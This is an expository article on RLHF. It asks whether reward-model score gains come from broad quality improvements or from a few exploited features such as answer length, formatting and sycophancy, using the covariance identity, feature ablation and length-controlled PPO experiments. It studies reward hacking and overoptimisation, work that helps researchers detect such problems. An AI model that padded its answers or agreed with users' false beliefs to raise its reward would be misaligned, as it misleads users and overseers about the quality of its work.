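# Whether RLHF reward gains reflect broad quality shifts or a few exploited features

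## What RLHF optimises and what it means for a feature to explain a reward gain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and further training then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. The method suits qualities such as helpfulness, which people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. Much of its reputation comes from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that human raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a model with 175 billion that had no comparable training.

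RLHF trains the model to raise its reward score, so a rise is expected. It is harder to say what the rise consists of. The answers may have become slightly better in many ways, or the model may have picked up a few habits that happen to score well, such as writing at greater length, using more bullet points, agreeing with the user or sounding sure of itself. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced most of the rise in two of their three experiments to longer answers.

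### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Training starts from the base policy, which is the language model before RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here are pieces of text. The base policy has usually already learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Annotators then see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Each record holds a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻.

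A reward model turns such records into a score r(x, y) for any answer y to any prompt x. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as it can make them. In other words it minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), the loss that *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) writes out for its own reward model.

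The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt would change no prediction, so the comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more awkward problem, which is that many different reward functions fit the same preferences. The data may not show whether annotators chose an answer for its length or for something that tends to come with length, and more data of the same kind might not resolve this.

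The next stage changes the language model itself. Writing π₀ for the base policy and π for the policy in training, the aim is to maximise, on average over prompts,

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the mean score of the answers that π writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's distribution over answers has moved from π₀'s, and β sets the cost of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model learned its scores on a limited range of text and can go badly wrong outside it. This objective has an exact solution:

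π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The new policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(t × score), where t = 1/β is the tilt strength. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the tilt multiplies its odds against the other by exp(t). Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers alike can still produce different policies. An answer with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero, whatever its score.

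Four procedures recur in the experiments. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, scores them, subtracts the KL penalty and shifts the policy towards the better-scoring answers, using clipping to keep each update small. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this procedure. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its loss comes from solving the formula above for r and substituting the result into Bradley–Terry, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the full derivation. Best-of-n samples n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the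 policy.

### When the score and the quality part company

The reward gain is the trained policy's mean reward-model score minus the base policy's on the same prompts. Using the same prompts cancels any arbitrary constant the reward model adds to all scores for a given prompt. The true reward is how good an answer is by the standard the reward model is meant to capture. Nobody observes it directly, so most experiments use a stronger "gold" reward model instead.

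*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of how the reward being optimised diverges from the quality it is meant to represent. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the annotators and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on these labels, and a policy was then optimised against them using PPO or best-of-n. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and a and b depend on factors such as the size of the smaller reward model. A KL penalty made the gold score level off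 earlier, much as stopping the run early would have, and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao et al. warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues also worked through a simple case in which the reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) points of true reward, so if noise makes up half the variance, half of the gain in score is noise. The true reward never falls in this case, but it did in the experiments, so they infer that the noise must have a different distribution or that something else caused the fall. Their curves don't show whether the error comes from one feature of the answers or thousands.

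Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao's formula to DPO-type methods and finds that correcting for length does not eliminate the decline. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward comes from checking answers against written criteria, the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training measure kept rising to 72%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, so beyond a certain KL divergence only more data helps.

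The gold score does not always fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that if a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, its ranking is still perfect and best-of-n does no harm. An error does damage when it correlates with something that optimisation can increase. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters under a KL penalty and found that the gold score levelled off and hardly dropped. They also computed the share of the reward gain not matched by a gain in gold reward, 1 − (gain in gold reward / reward gain). By the end of training this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pairing of policy and reward model.

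### Concentrated or broad, useful or exploited

A feature is a measurable property of an answer, such as the number of list items or whether the answer agrees with the user. A feature's share of the gain is the fraction of the reward gain that a stated method attributes to it. The tilt formula gives one such method, which depends on how features vary together. A gain is concentrated if a few features account for most of it, and broad if many features each account for a little. An exploited feature is one whose increase raises the reward-model score but raises the true reward much less or not at all.

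A reward gain can be concentrated in a few features without those features being exploited. If a base policy answers everything in English and RLHF teaches it to reply in the user's language, its reward rises sharply. Nearly all of the gain comes from one feature, but the answers are better for users who write in Portuguese. A gain can also be broad without any improvement in quality. If a reward model has a thousand small quirks, such as scoring answers slightly higher for semicolons or a certain adverb, a policy that learns all of them gains reward through many features but writes answers no better than before. The more familiar cases are a policy that pads every answer because longer answers score well, whose gain is concentrated and worthless, and a policy that makes slightly fewer errors of every kind, whose gain is broad and real.

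A feature's appearance does not show whether it is exploited. Wang and colleagues had a language model describe pairs of answers that were nearly equal in gold reward but far apart in reward-model score. Closing summaries, which looked like a likely exploit, appeared mainly in the higher-scoring answers. But when the researchers deleted the summaries and scored the answers again, the gold score fell more than the reward-model score in most pairings. The same experiments show that whether a gain reflects quality and whether a few visible features explain it can have different answers. Much of the gain was not matched by gold reward, but eight deletion rules for visible habits such as formatting and disclaimers explained only 6% to 30% of that unmatched part.

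### Four ways to test a feature

One test compares the two policies' answers at equal values of the feature. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and measured the reward gain within each group. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to a judge's choices and set its length term to zero to estimate the result if both models had written equally long answers. Both methods show how much improvement remains when the feature does not differ, but they need the two policies' answers to overlap on that feature. If the trained policy writes 400 words where the base policy writes 100, few answers can be compared at equal length, and a regression will still produce an estimate despite having little data to support it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024)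 notes that this weakness may affect some of its own length-controlled results.

A more drastic experiment replaces the reward model with a reward for the feature alone. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with a reward of 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when the answer has the target length L. If judges like the resulting policy as much as one from ordinary RLHF, the feature is enough to produce that much improvement, but this doesn't show that ordinary RLHF produced its improvement the same way. Training for one feature also changes others. The length-trained policies beat a baseline that picked the longest of eight answers from the base policy, even in settings where the baseline's answers were longer, so something besides length had changed.

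Ablation removes the feature after training. It can be done on the finished text, as when Wang and colleagues deleted headings or summaries and left every other character unchanged. It can also be done inside the model. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal activations as a small number of active, often nameable, features. They trained an adapter to turn these features up or down, then cancelled its changes to one category of features at a time and measured the preference loss, which the adapter had been trained to minimise. Ablation shows what the finished product depends on, but not what training would have produced without the feature.

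To test whether a reward gain depends on a feature, the experimenter has to forbid the feature before training, or at least penalise it. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward and trained with GRPO. Answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. If a gain disappears when the feature is banned, it depended on that feature. If it survives, it may have been broad all along, or the policy may have exploited another feature instead. Distinguishing these cases requires checking both the other features and the true reward.

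### Why a feature can pass one test and fail another

Suppose a reward model adds one point if an answer has headings, bullet points or both. The base policy writes neither and the trained policy writes both. Deleting the headings from the trained policy's answers doesn't change their score, because the bullets remain. If training rewards only headings, the policy still gains the full point. If training forbids headings, the policy gains the full point by using bullets. Comparing answers with equal numbers of headings gives no result, because the two policies never overlap in how many headings they use. These results are all correct, even though headings explain all of the gain in the second test and none of it in the first and third.

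Actual reward models behave somewhat like this. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed formatting piece by piece from 18,537 answers by trained policies. Removing headings and bold text lowered the mean score by 0.174 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.028. Removing all the formatting at once lowered it by 0.485, or 2.4 times the sum of the separate drops. Ferrao and colleagues found a similar surplus inside a 9-billion-parameter model. Cancelling the style features raised the preference loss by 0.75, cancelling the features for honesty, safety and similar qualities raised it by 0.21, and cancelling both sets raised it by 1.64. Ablating one feature at a time and adding up the shares will therefore miss part of the gain.

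Features also tend to change together. A policy that learns to write more headings will tend to write longer answers, whether or not the reward model rewards length itself. In the same forecasting study, Wang and colleagues changed how much a reward model rewarded chosen features and predicted, before training, how the policy's habits would change. A prediction based on the deletion scores explained 50% of the change after 200 steps. Another, based on the covariance between each feature and the change in reward across answers to the same prompt, explained 82%. The difference came from length, which can't be deleted from an answer the way a heading can.

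### The mediator problem

Refining these tests does not by itself solve the problem of length. A longer answer may be better because it says more. Length is then a mediator, a step between the model's ability and the quality of its answer, and holding it fixed removes real quality along with any padding. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator and deliberately remove its effect. That is sensible for a leaderboard that developers might game, but the result does not measure the gain in true reward.

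An experiment with practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate the effect of length from that of quality. The researchers had a language model write legal work products at several levels of quality, and the better versions were almost always longer. The lawyers chose the best version over a weaker one in 70.3% of 300 comparisons. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker versions to be longer than the better ones by about as much as they had previously been shorter, and showed the new pairs to the same lawyers. The better version now won 43.7% of comparisons. If the reversal flipped the effect of length and changed nothing else, about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. The researchers decline to call that share a bias, since the longer drafts may have contained more useful analysis and the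 rewriting may have changed their quality in other ways.

Telling padding from content requires a measure other than word count, such as a list of the items an answer must contain. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) uses such lists to study what models leave out when they have a note that the user likes short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it kept fell from 88% to 70%. GPT-6 Luna, which was terser to begin with, went from 162 words to 108, and its share fell from 97% to 94%. How much quality is lost evidently depends on the model and on how much is cut, so a length-controlled result for one policy is a poor guide to how much of another policy's length was padding.

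## How optimisation divides a reward gain among features

Most of the tests described so far need a trained policy. If training were ideal, one could calculate each feature's share of the gain before training, using only the base policy's answers and their scores. The calculation needs only the tilt formula and the definition of covariance.

### The covariance identity

Fix one prompt and let E₀ stand for an average over the base policy's answers to it. The ideal policy at tilt strength t is

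π_t(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(t·r(x, y)) / Z(t), with Z(t) = E₀[exp(t·r)],

where the normaliser Z(t) makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that no other policy does as well, using only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. For any policy q, the training objective rearranges to

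E_q[r] − (1/t)·KL(q ‖ π₀) = (1/t)·log Z(t) − (1/t)·KL(q ‖ π_t).

Only the last term depends on q. It subtracts nothing if q equals π_t and something otherwise, so π_t is the unique optimum.

Now take any feature g, such as the number of words in an answer. Its mean under the ideal policy is E₀[g·exp(t·r)]/Z(t). Subtracting the old mean E₀[g] and putting both terms over Z(t) gives

E_t[g] − E₀[g] = (E₀[g·exp(t·r)] − E₀[g]·E₀[exp(t·r)]) / Z(t) = Cov₀(g, exp(t·r)) / Z(t).

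*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) states this as a theorem for any bounded feature. Biologists use the same formula for natural selection, where the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. Here exp(t·r) corresponds to reproductive success.

How much optimisation changes a feature depends on how much that feature already varies across the base policy's answers. If a yes-or-no feature appears in a fraction p of those answers, the fraction changes by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z(t), where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(t·r) among answers with and without the feature. Suppose a bulleted list adds one point to any answer's score, the rest of the score is unrelated to lists, and t = 1. If the base policy uses lists in half of its answers, optimisation raises that share to 73%. If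 it uses them in 1%, the share rises to 2.7%. Lists therefore add 0.23 points to the reward gain in the first case and less than 0.02 in the second, even though each list adds one point in both cases.

Shapira and colleagues also derive that, as t increases, the mean of g changes at the rate Cov_t(g, r), the covariance under the policy reached so far. At t = 0 this is the base policy, so weak optimisation changes the mean by roughly t·Cov₀(g, r). In their experiments, the sign of this covariance predicted whether best-of-n would make a model agree more or less with users' false beliefs.

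### From covariances to shares

Write the reward as a sum of parts, r = r₁ + … + r_k. The changes in the parts' means add up to the reward gain, so the share of part i is

Cov₀(r_i, exp(t·r)) / Cov₀(r, exp(t·r)),

which for small t is close to Cov₀(r_i, r)/Var₀(r). Over many prompts, one averages the covariances and the variances before dividing. If the parts vary independently, a part's share under weak optimisation is its fraction of the variance. The simple case that Gao and colleagues worked through, true reward plus independent noise, is an instance with two parts.

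A reward model outputs a single number, so the researcher has to choose how to divide it among features. The simplest way is to fit a linear regression of the score on one feature and count the prediction as that feature's part. If the feature and the score have correlation ρ, the regression explains a fraction ρ² of the score's variance, and the feature's share of the gain is also ρ². A correlation of 0.3 gives a share of 9%, and a feature needs a correlation of about 0.71 to account for half the gain. These shares predict how the gain would divide for an ideal policy under weak optimisation, whereas Singhal and colleagues measured length's share in policies trained with PPO.

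The relevant correlation is the one among answers to the same prompt, because the policy can change its answers but not its prompts. Pooling answers from different prompts can give a very different figure, for instance if hard questions receive longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing length bias from reward scores. On one set of prompts, the method cut the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, all four state-of-the-art reward models they tested ended with negative correlations, and three of these were further from zero than before the correction.

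Correlated features make the division ambiguous. In Lamparth and colleagues' analysis, the base policy's features follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with weights c. The ideal policy shifts the feature means by t·Σc, so a feature with zero weight still moves if it is correlated with one that has weight. Suppose a reward model scores length alone, and the number of headings has a correlation of 0.6 with length. At t = 1, measured in standard deviations, length rises by 1 and headings by 0.6. Regressing the score on headings alone attributes 36% of the gain to headings, while regressing it on both features attributes none to them. The joint regression matches what this reward model computes, but researchers can run it only if they have thought to measure length.

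Shares can also be negative. For example, a reward model might reward detail and penalise length, with variances of 1 for the detail term and 0.25 for the length term. If the two terms have a correlation of −0.8 because detailed answers tend to be longer, then under weak optimisation detail accounts for 133% of the gain and the length penalty for −33%.

### Two policies with the same gain

Suppose two reward models each produce a score that is the sum of independent, normally distributed parts with mean 0, and the score's total variance is 1. In case A, one part has variance 0.5 and fifty others have variance 0.01 each. In case B, a hundred parts have variance 0.01 each. Tilting a normal density with mean 0 and variance v moves its mean to t·v and leaves its variance unchanged, because −z²/(2v) + t·z equals −(z − t·v)²/(2v) plus a constant. At t = 1, each part's mean therefore rises by the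 part's variance, and the total gain is 1 in both cases.

The KL divergence is also the same in A and B. Setting q = π_t in Dymetman's identity shows that it equals t·E_t[r] − log Z(t). For a normal score with mean 0 and variance 1, log Z(t) is t²/2, so at t = 1 the divergence is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The total scores have the same distribution in A and B at every t, so plotting reward against KL divergence cannot distinguish them.

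In A, the large feature supplies half the gain and moves by 0.71 of its standard deviation (0.5 divided by the square root of 0.5), while each of the fifty others moves by 0.1 of its standard deviation. In B, every feature moves by 0.1 of its standard deviation and supplies 1% of the gain.

The effective number of features, 1/Σs_i², summarises a set of shares s₁, …, s_k in a single number. It equals k when k features have equal shares, so it is 100 for B. For A it is 1/(0.25 + 50 × 0.0001), or about 3.9, although half of A's gain comes from fifty small features. Spreading that half over 5,000 features would raise the number only to 4.0. The effective number can therefore be low even when many small features together produce a large part of the gain.

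The effective number also depends on how finely the researcher divides the features. If A's large part were "formatting", and this turned out to be ten independent habits of equal size, the effective number would rise to 33 even though the policy was the same. Whether a gain counts as concentrated therefore depends partly on which habits the researcher treats as a single feature, and comparisons between studies make sense only if they group habits in similar ways.

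This holds whether or not the parts improve the answers. Replacing g with the true reward in the same identity gives the change in true reward. The true reward rises by 0.5 in A if the large part is pure error and the fifty small ones are real quality, and it rises by the same amount in B if fifty of the parts are errors and fifty are real quality.

### Why studies find the large feature first

Suppose a researcher samples answers from the base and trained policies and tests whether a feature's mean has moved. The usual standard is a 5% significance level with 80% power, which means that the test detects a real shift four times out of five. For a shift of d standard deviations this takes about

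2·(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

answers from each model. The shift of 0.71 needs about 32 answers per model, and a shift of 0.1 needs about 1,570. Using the same prompts for both models can lower these figures, but their ratio stays at about fifty if the saving is similar for all features.

With 32 answers per model, the test would flag any given small part about 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if nothing had moved. Only an observed shift of about 0.49 or more is significant at this sample size, so a small part that passed would look far bigger than it is. Correcting for the 51 features in A raises the number of answers needed per model to about 69 for the large part and 3,400 for a small one. Researchers also tend to test features they have already noticed, and a reader is much more likely to notice a shift of 0.71 than one of 0.1. Researchers studying named features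 would therefore find the concentrated part of A early and might find nothing in B, even though both policies gained the same reward.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend counting a feature as changed only if its shift exceeds a chosen multiple of the standard error. This guards against false alarms, though they note that a multiple of one gives only about 68% confidence. But the fifty small shifts in A together account for half the gain, and in a study of moderate size, most of them would count as no change under this rule.

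The small parts are much easier to detect together. Their sum has a variance of 0.5 and moves by 0.71 standard deviations, the same as the large part, so 32 answers per model are enough to detect the shift. Researchers can calculate this sum by subtracting the large feature's part from the score, without identifying the small features. They can therefore show that half of a gain comes from features other than length without knowing which ones.

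### When the base policy's shares mislead

In A and B the shares stay the same at every t, which is peculiar to the normal distribution. Suppose instead that the reward is the sum of two independent parts, one normal with variance 0.889 and the other exponential with rate 3 and variance 0.111. The exponential part might be a habit that most answers show a little and a few show to excess. Tilting changes the exponential part's rate from 3 to 3 − t, so its mean rises from 1/3 to 1/(3 − t), while the normal part's mean rises by 0.889t.

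| Tilt strength t | Gain from the normal part | Gain from the exponential part | Exponential part's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.78 | 0.67 | 27% |
| 2.9 | 2.58 | 9.67 | 79% |

A researcher who computed shares from the base policy would put this habit at 11% and call it minor. The last row is a very strong tilt, with a KL divergence of about 29, compared with 2.7 at t = 2. At t = 3 the normaliser becomes infinite and the ideal policy no longer exists. Dymetman's result requires a finite normaliser, which is guaranteed if scores have an upper limit. A real reward model has such a limit when answers are limited in length, though the shares can still shift a long way before the limit matters. If scores have no upper limit and their tails are heavier than exponential, the normaliser is infinite at every positive t, and *Catastrophic Goodhart*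 (2024) argues that a KL penalty then fails to control errors in the reward.

Stronger optimisation can even reverse whether a feature becomes more or less common. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose half of the base policy's answers have a feature, and all of these score 1. Of the remaining answers, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5. Answers with the feature score higher on average (1 against 0.05), so weak optimisation makes the feature more common, and at t = 0.5 about 60% of answers have it. By t = 2, the rare answers that score 5 dominate, and only 3% of answers still have the feature.

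Base-policy shares hold at any strength if the average of r_i among answers with total score r is a straight line in r. Tilting changes an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its total score, so under this condition r_i's gain is always the same fraction of r's gain. Independent normal parts meet the condition, but the exponential part does not. Its average curves upwards because a very high total is probably due to that part. For a real feature, a researcher can plot this average against the score, but only as far as the highest scores in the sample.

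One can also estimate the shares at larger t directly by drawing many answers from the base policy, weighting each in proportion to exp(t·r), and comparing the weighted and unweighted means of each part. Aouad and colleagues used such weights to check that their scaling result for best-of-n also held for the ideal KL-penalised policy. The estimate becomes less reliable as t grows because a few answers receive most of the weight. If scores are normal with variance 1, a thousand weighted answers are about as informative as 370 unweighted ones at t = 1 and 18 at t = 2.

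### Best-of-n

Best-of-n has its own version of the identity. Let U(y) be the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y. A given draw y wins if the other n − 1 draws all score no higher, which happens with probability U(y)ⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws can be the winner. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the original probability of y by n·U(y)ⁿ⁻¹. Assuming no ties, Shapira and colleagues obtain

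E_n[g] − E₀[g] = n·Cov₀(g, Uⁿ⁻¹),

where E_n is the average over answers that best-of-n selects. Only the ranking of answers matters here, whereas under a KL penalty the size of the scores matters too. In cases A and B, best-of-4 raises the mean score by 1.03 and divides the gain exactly as tilting does, since the straight-line condition covers any reweighting by total score.

Researchers usually compute the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats this expression as an upper bound. In one of its examples, the base policy has only two equally likely answers, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n.

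If there are no ties, the answer selected by best-of-n outscores a fresh answer from the base policy with probability n/(n + 1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that this win rate is within one percentage point of the best achievable at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n is therefore a reasonable and simple substitute for the ideal policy if the aim is to win comparisons. The result does not extend to how the reward gain is divided among features. A feature with a long upper tail can account for a different fraction of the gain under best-of-n than under tilting, because best-of-n selection depends only on which answer ranks first, not on how far ahead it is.

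### What the ideal policy leaves out

Shapira and colleagues assume exact optimisation, with the distribution of answers chosen separately for each prompt. Actual training only approximates this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other factors that affect a PPO run, including how it samples answers, controls the variance of its updates, and assigns credit to individual words for the whole answer's score.

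A network also has to serve all prompts with the same weights, so gradient descent can move some features more easily than others. Writing longer answers may raise the reward on almost every prompt, whereas getting more facts right requires different changes for different questions. Training therefore plausibly moves length sooner than the identity predicts. As a toy example, suppose the reward has two independent normal parts, each with half the variance, so that the ideal policy gives each half the gain. Suppose also that gradient ascent closes the distance to the ideal mean ten times faster for one part than for the other. When the fast part has covered 90% of its distance, the slow part has covered 21%, and the fast part accounts for 81% of the gain. Further training would even out the shares, but a run that stops early keeps the imbalance.

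Sampling can similarly limit the gain from rare features. The ideal policy can greatly raise the probability of an answer that the base policy writes once in a million attempts. But PPO cannot reinforce an answer it never samples, so a very rare, high-scoring answer may contribute nothing to the gain PPO achieves.

In practice, t is also hard to determine. PPO implementations often divide rewards by their current standard deviation to keep training stable. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this effectively multiplies β by that standard deviation. With β set to 0.05 and a standard deviation of 4, the effective β is 0.2, so t is 5 instead of 20. Both values change during training as the spread of scores changes.

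Despite these gaps, covariances predict a good deal about real policies, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues found in their forecasting study. But their forecast covered only 200 training steps, and the exponential example is a reason to be cautious about extending it to much stronger optimisation.

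## Response length in three PPO experiments

Singhal and colleagues studied length because almost every project of the time that used RLHF to make a model more helpful had ended up with longer answers. Their paper, revised in 2024, measures how much of the reward gain comes from length and how much of the improvement in judged quality a policy can get by training only for length. On one of their three tasks, length looks much more important by one measurement than by the other.

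### Tasks and training

The policies and reward models were versions of LLaMA-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. To save memory, the researchers trained them with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The KL coefficient β was 0.04, and each PPO run took 150 to 200 steps.

The tasks differ in where the preferences come from. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between two long answers to an open question. Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers from StackExchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in a conversation with an assistant, all written by a language model. The model wrote one reply in each pair under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and that reply counts as rejected without any human comparison.

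The researchers compared pairs of policies by having a panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on three OpenAI models including GPT-4, choose between the policies' answers to 500 held-out prompts. The panel preferred the PPO policy to the base policy 58% of the time on WebGPT and Stack and 63% of the time on RLCD.

PPO also made the answers longer. Mean length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 257 on Stack, and 59 to 94 on RLCD. Sampling stopped at about 256 tokens, so nearly every Stack answer after PPO must have reached the limit. Several of the examples in the paper break off mid-sentence.

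Only some of the added text is padding. One WebGPT question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The base policy answered in a sentence about muscle memory, while the PPO policy wrote a paragraph that went on to discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions. Another question asks which mixture a strong magnet can separate. The base policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO policy chose iron nails and aluminium nails, which is correct, and then explained in several sentences why the other options were wrong.

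### The gain at equal length

To see how much of the reward gain remained at equal length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket they subtracted the base policy's mean score from the PPO policy's. They then averaged the differences, giving each bucket a weight w_b equal to its fraction of all the answers from both policies. The result is the non-length reward gain:

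NRG = Σ_b w_b · (mean PPO score in b − mean base score in b).

Suppose that 80% of the base policy's answers are short and score 0, and 20% are long and score 1. After training, only 20% are short, and answers of either length score 0.1 more. The mean score rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Of this 0.7 increase, the non-length gain is 0.1, or 14%, and the other 0.6 comes from writing long answers more often. This division is exact if both policies supply the same number of answers and every length bucket contains some from each. Demographers use the same arithmetic to compare death rates between countries with different age distributions.

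On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 when responses of equal length were compared, which is 2.0% of the gain on the unrounded figures. At equal length, 0.25 of the 0.94 gain remained on RLCD (27.2%) and 0.48 of the 0.89 gain remained on Stack (53.4%). By this method, length accounts for 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack.

The researchers mention two possible explanations for the low figure of 47% for Stack. Answers there were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more. Technical questions may also require a policy to improve in other ways. If the first explanation is right, the figure is specific to this set-up, since a higher limit might have allowed the policy to gain much more from length.

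### Rewarding nothing but length

The buckets don't show whether judges care about the part of the reward gain that comes from length. To test this, the researchers replaced the reward model with a reward for hitting a target length and ran PPO as before. The resulting policies beat the base policy 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On Stack the figures were 59% and 58%, and on RLCD 64% and 63%. With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so none of these differences is distinguishable from chance.

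The surprising result is for Stack, where more than half of the reward gain was unrelated to length, yet a policy trained for length without the reward model did as well with the judges. The non-length part of the gain may have mattered little to the judges. Alternatively, training for length may have improved the answers in ways that made up for the absence of the reward model.

The baseline that kept the longest of eight base-policy answers did worse with the judges than length-only PPO, even though its answers were longer on WebGPT and RLCD. This is puzzling given the tilt formula. If the reward depends only on length, ideal optimisation multiplies the probability of every 150-token answer to a prompt by the same factor. This changes how often the policy writes 150-token answers, but not how good they are. Picking the longest of eight also leaves the quality of answers at each length unchanged.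 If length-only PPO were ideal, the two methods would therefore differ only in how often they produce each length, and the longer answers could lose only if the extra length did harm.

This may well have happened, because the longest of eight answers is often one in which the model rambled or failed to stop, whereas the length reward falls once an answer passes its target. The other possibility is that PPO changed what the policy writes at a given length. A policy trained to write 150 tokens every time might structure its answer for that length from the first sentence, by setting out more reasons or steps, while a base-policy answer may reach 150 tokens by accident. Comparing length-only PPO with the base policy at equal length would help distinguish these explanations.

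### Keeping answers short

If length is responsible for the gain, preventing the policy from using it should remove the gain. Singhal and colleagues tested this with several changes to PPO. They tripled β to 0.12, and they rescaled rewards by a running mean and standard deviation, which also changes the effective β. They added a length term to the reward that turns negative when an answer is longer than the base policy's average. They also removed answers from the training batches if they were more than 24 tokens longer than that average, so that no update would encourage them.

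Other changes were to the preference data. Balancing removed pairs until, for any given length difference, the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. Random pairing added 25% more pairs, each ranking a prompt's rejected answer above an answer to a different prompt. Another variant trained the reward model only on pairs whose two answers had received nearly equal scores from an earlier reward model.

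The table shows the mean length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| No PPO (base policy) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| β tripled | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rewards rescaled | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
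| Long answers dropped | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Balanced pairs | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Random pairing | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards produced answers 102 tokens shorter than standard PPO's, and the judges were almost evenly split between the two. The rescaled run achieved only 57% of the standard run's reward gain. The other 43% came with longer answers but no improvement that the judges could detect. To the extent that these judges stand in for the true reward, standard PPO exploited length over that range. The first 28 tokens of added length may have improved the answers, since the rescaled policy did about as well as standard PPO, which clearly beat the base policy.

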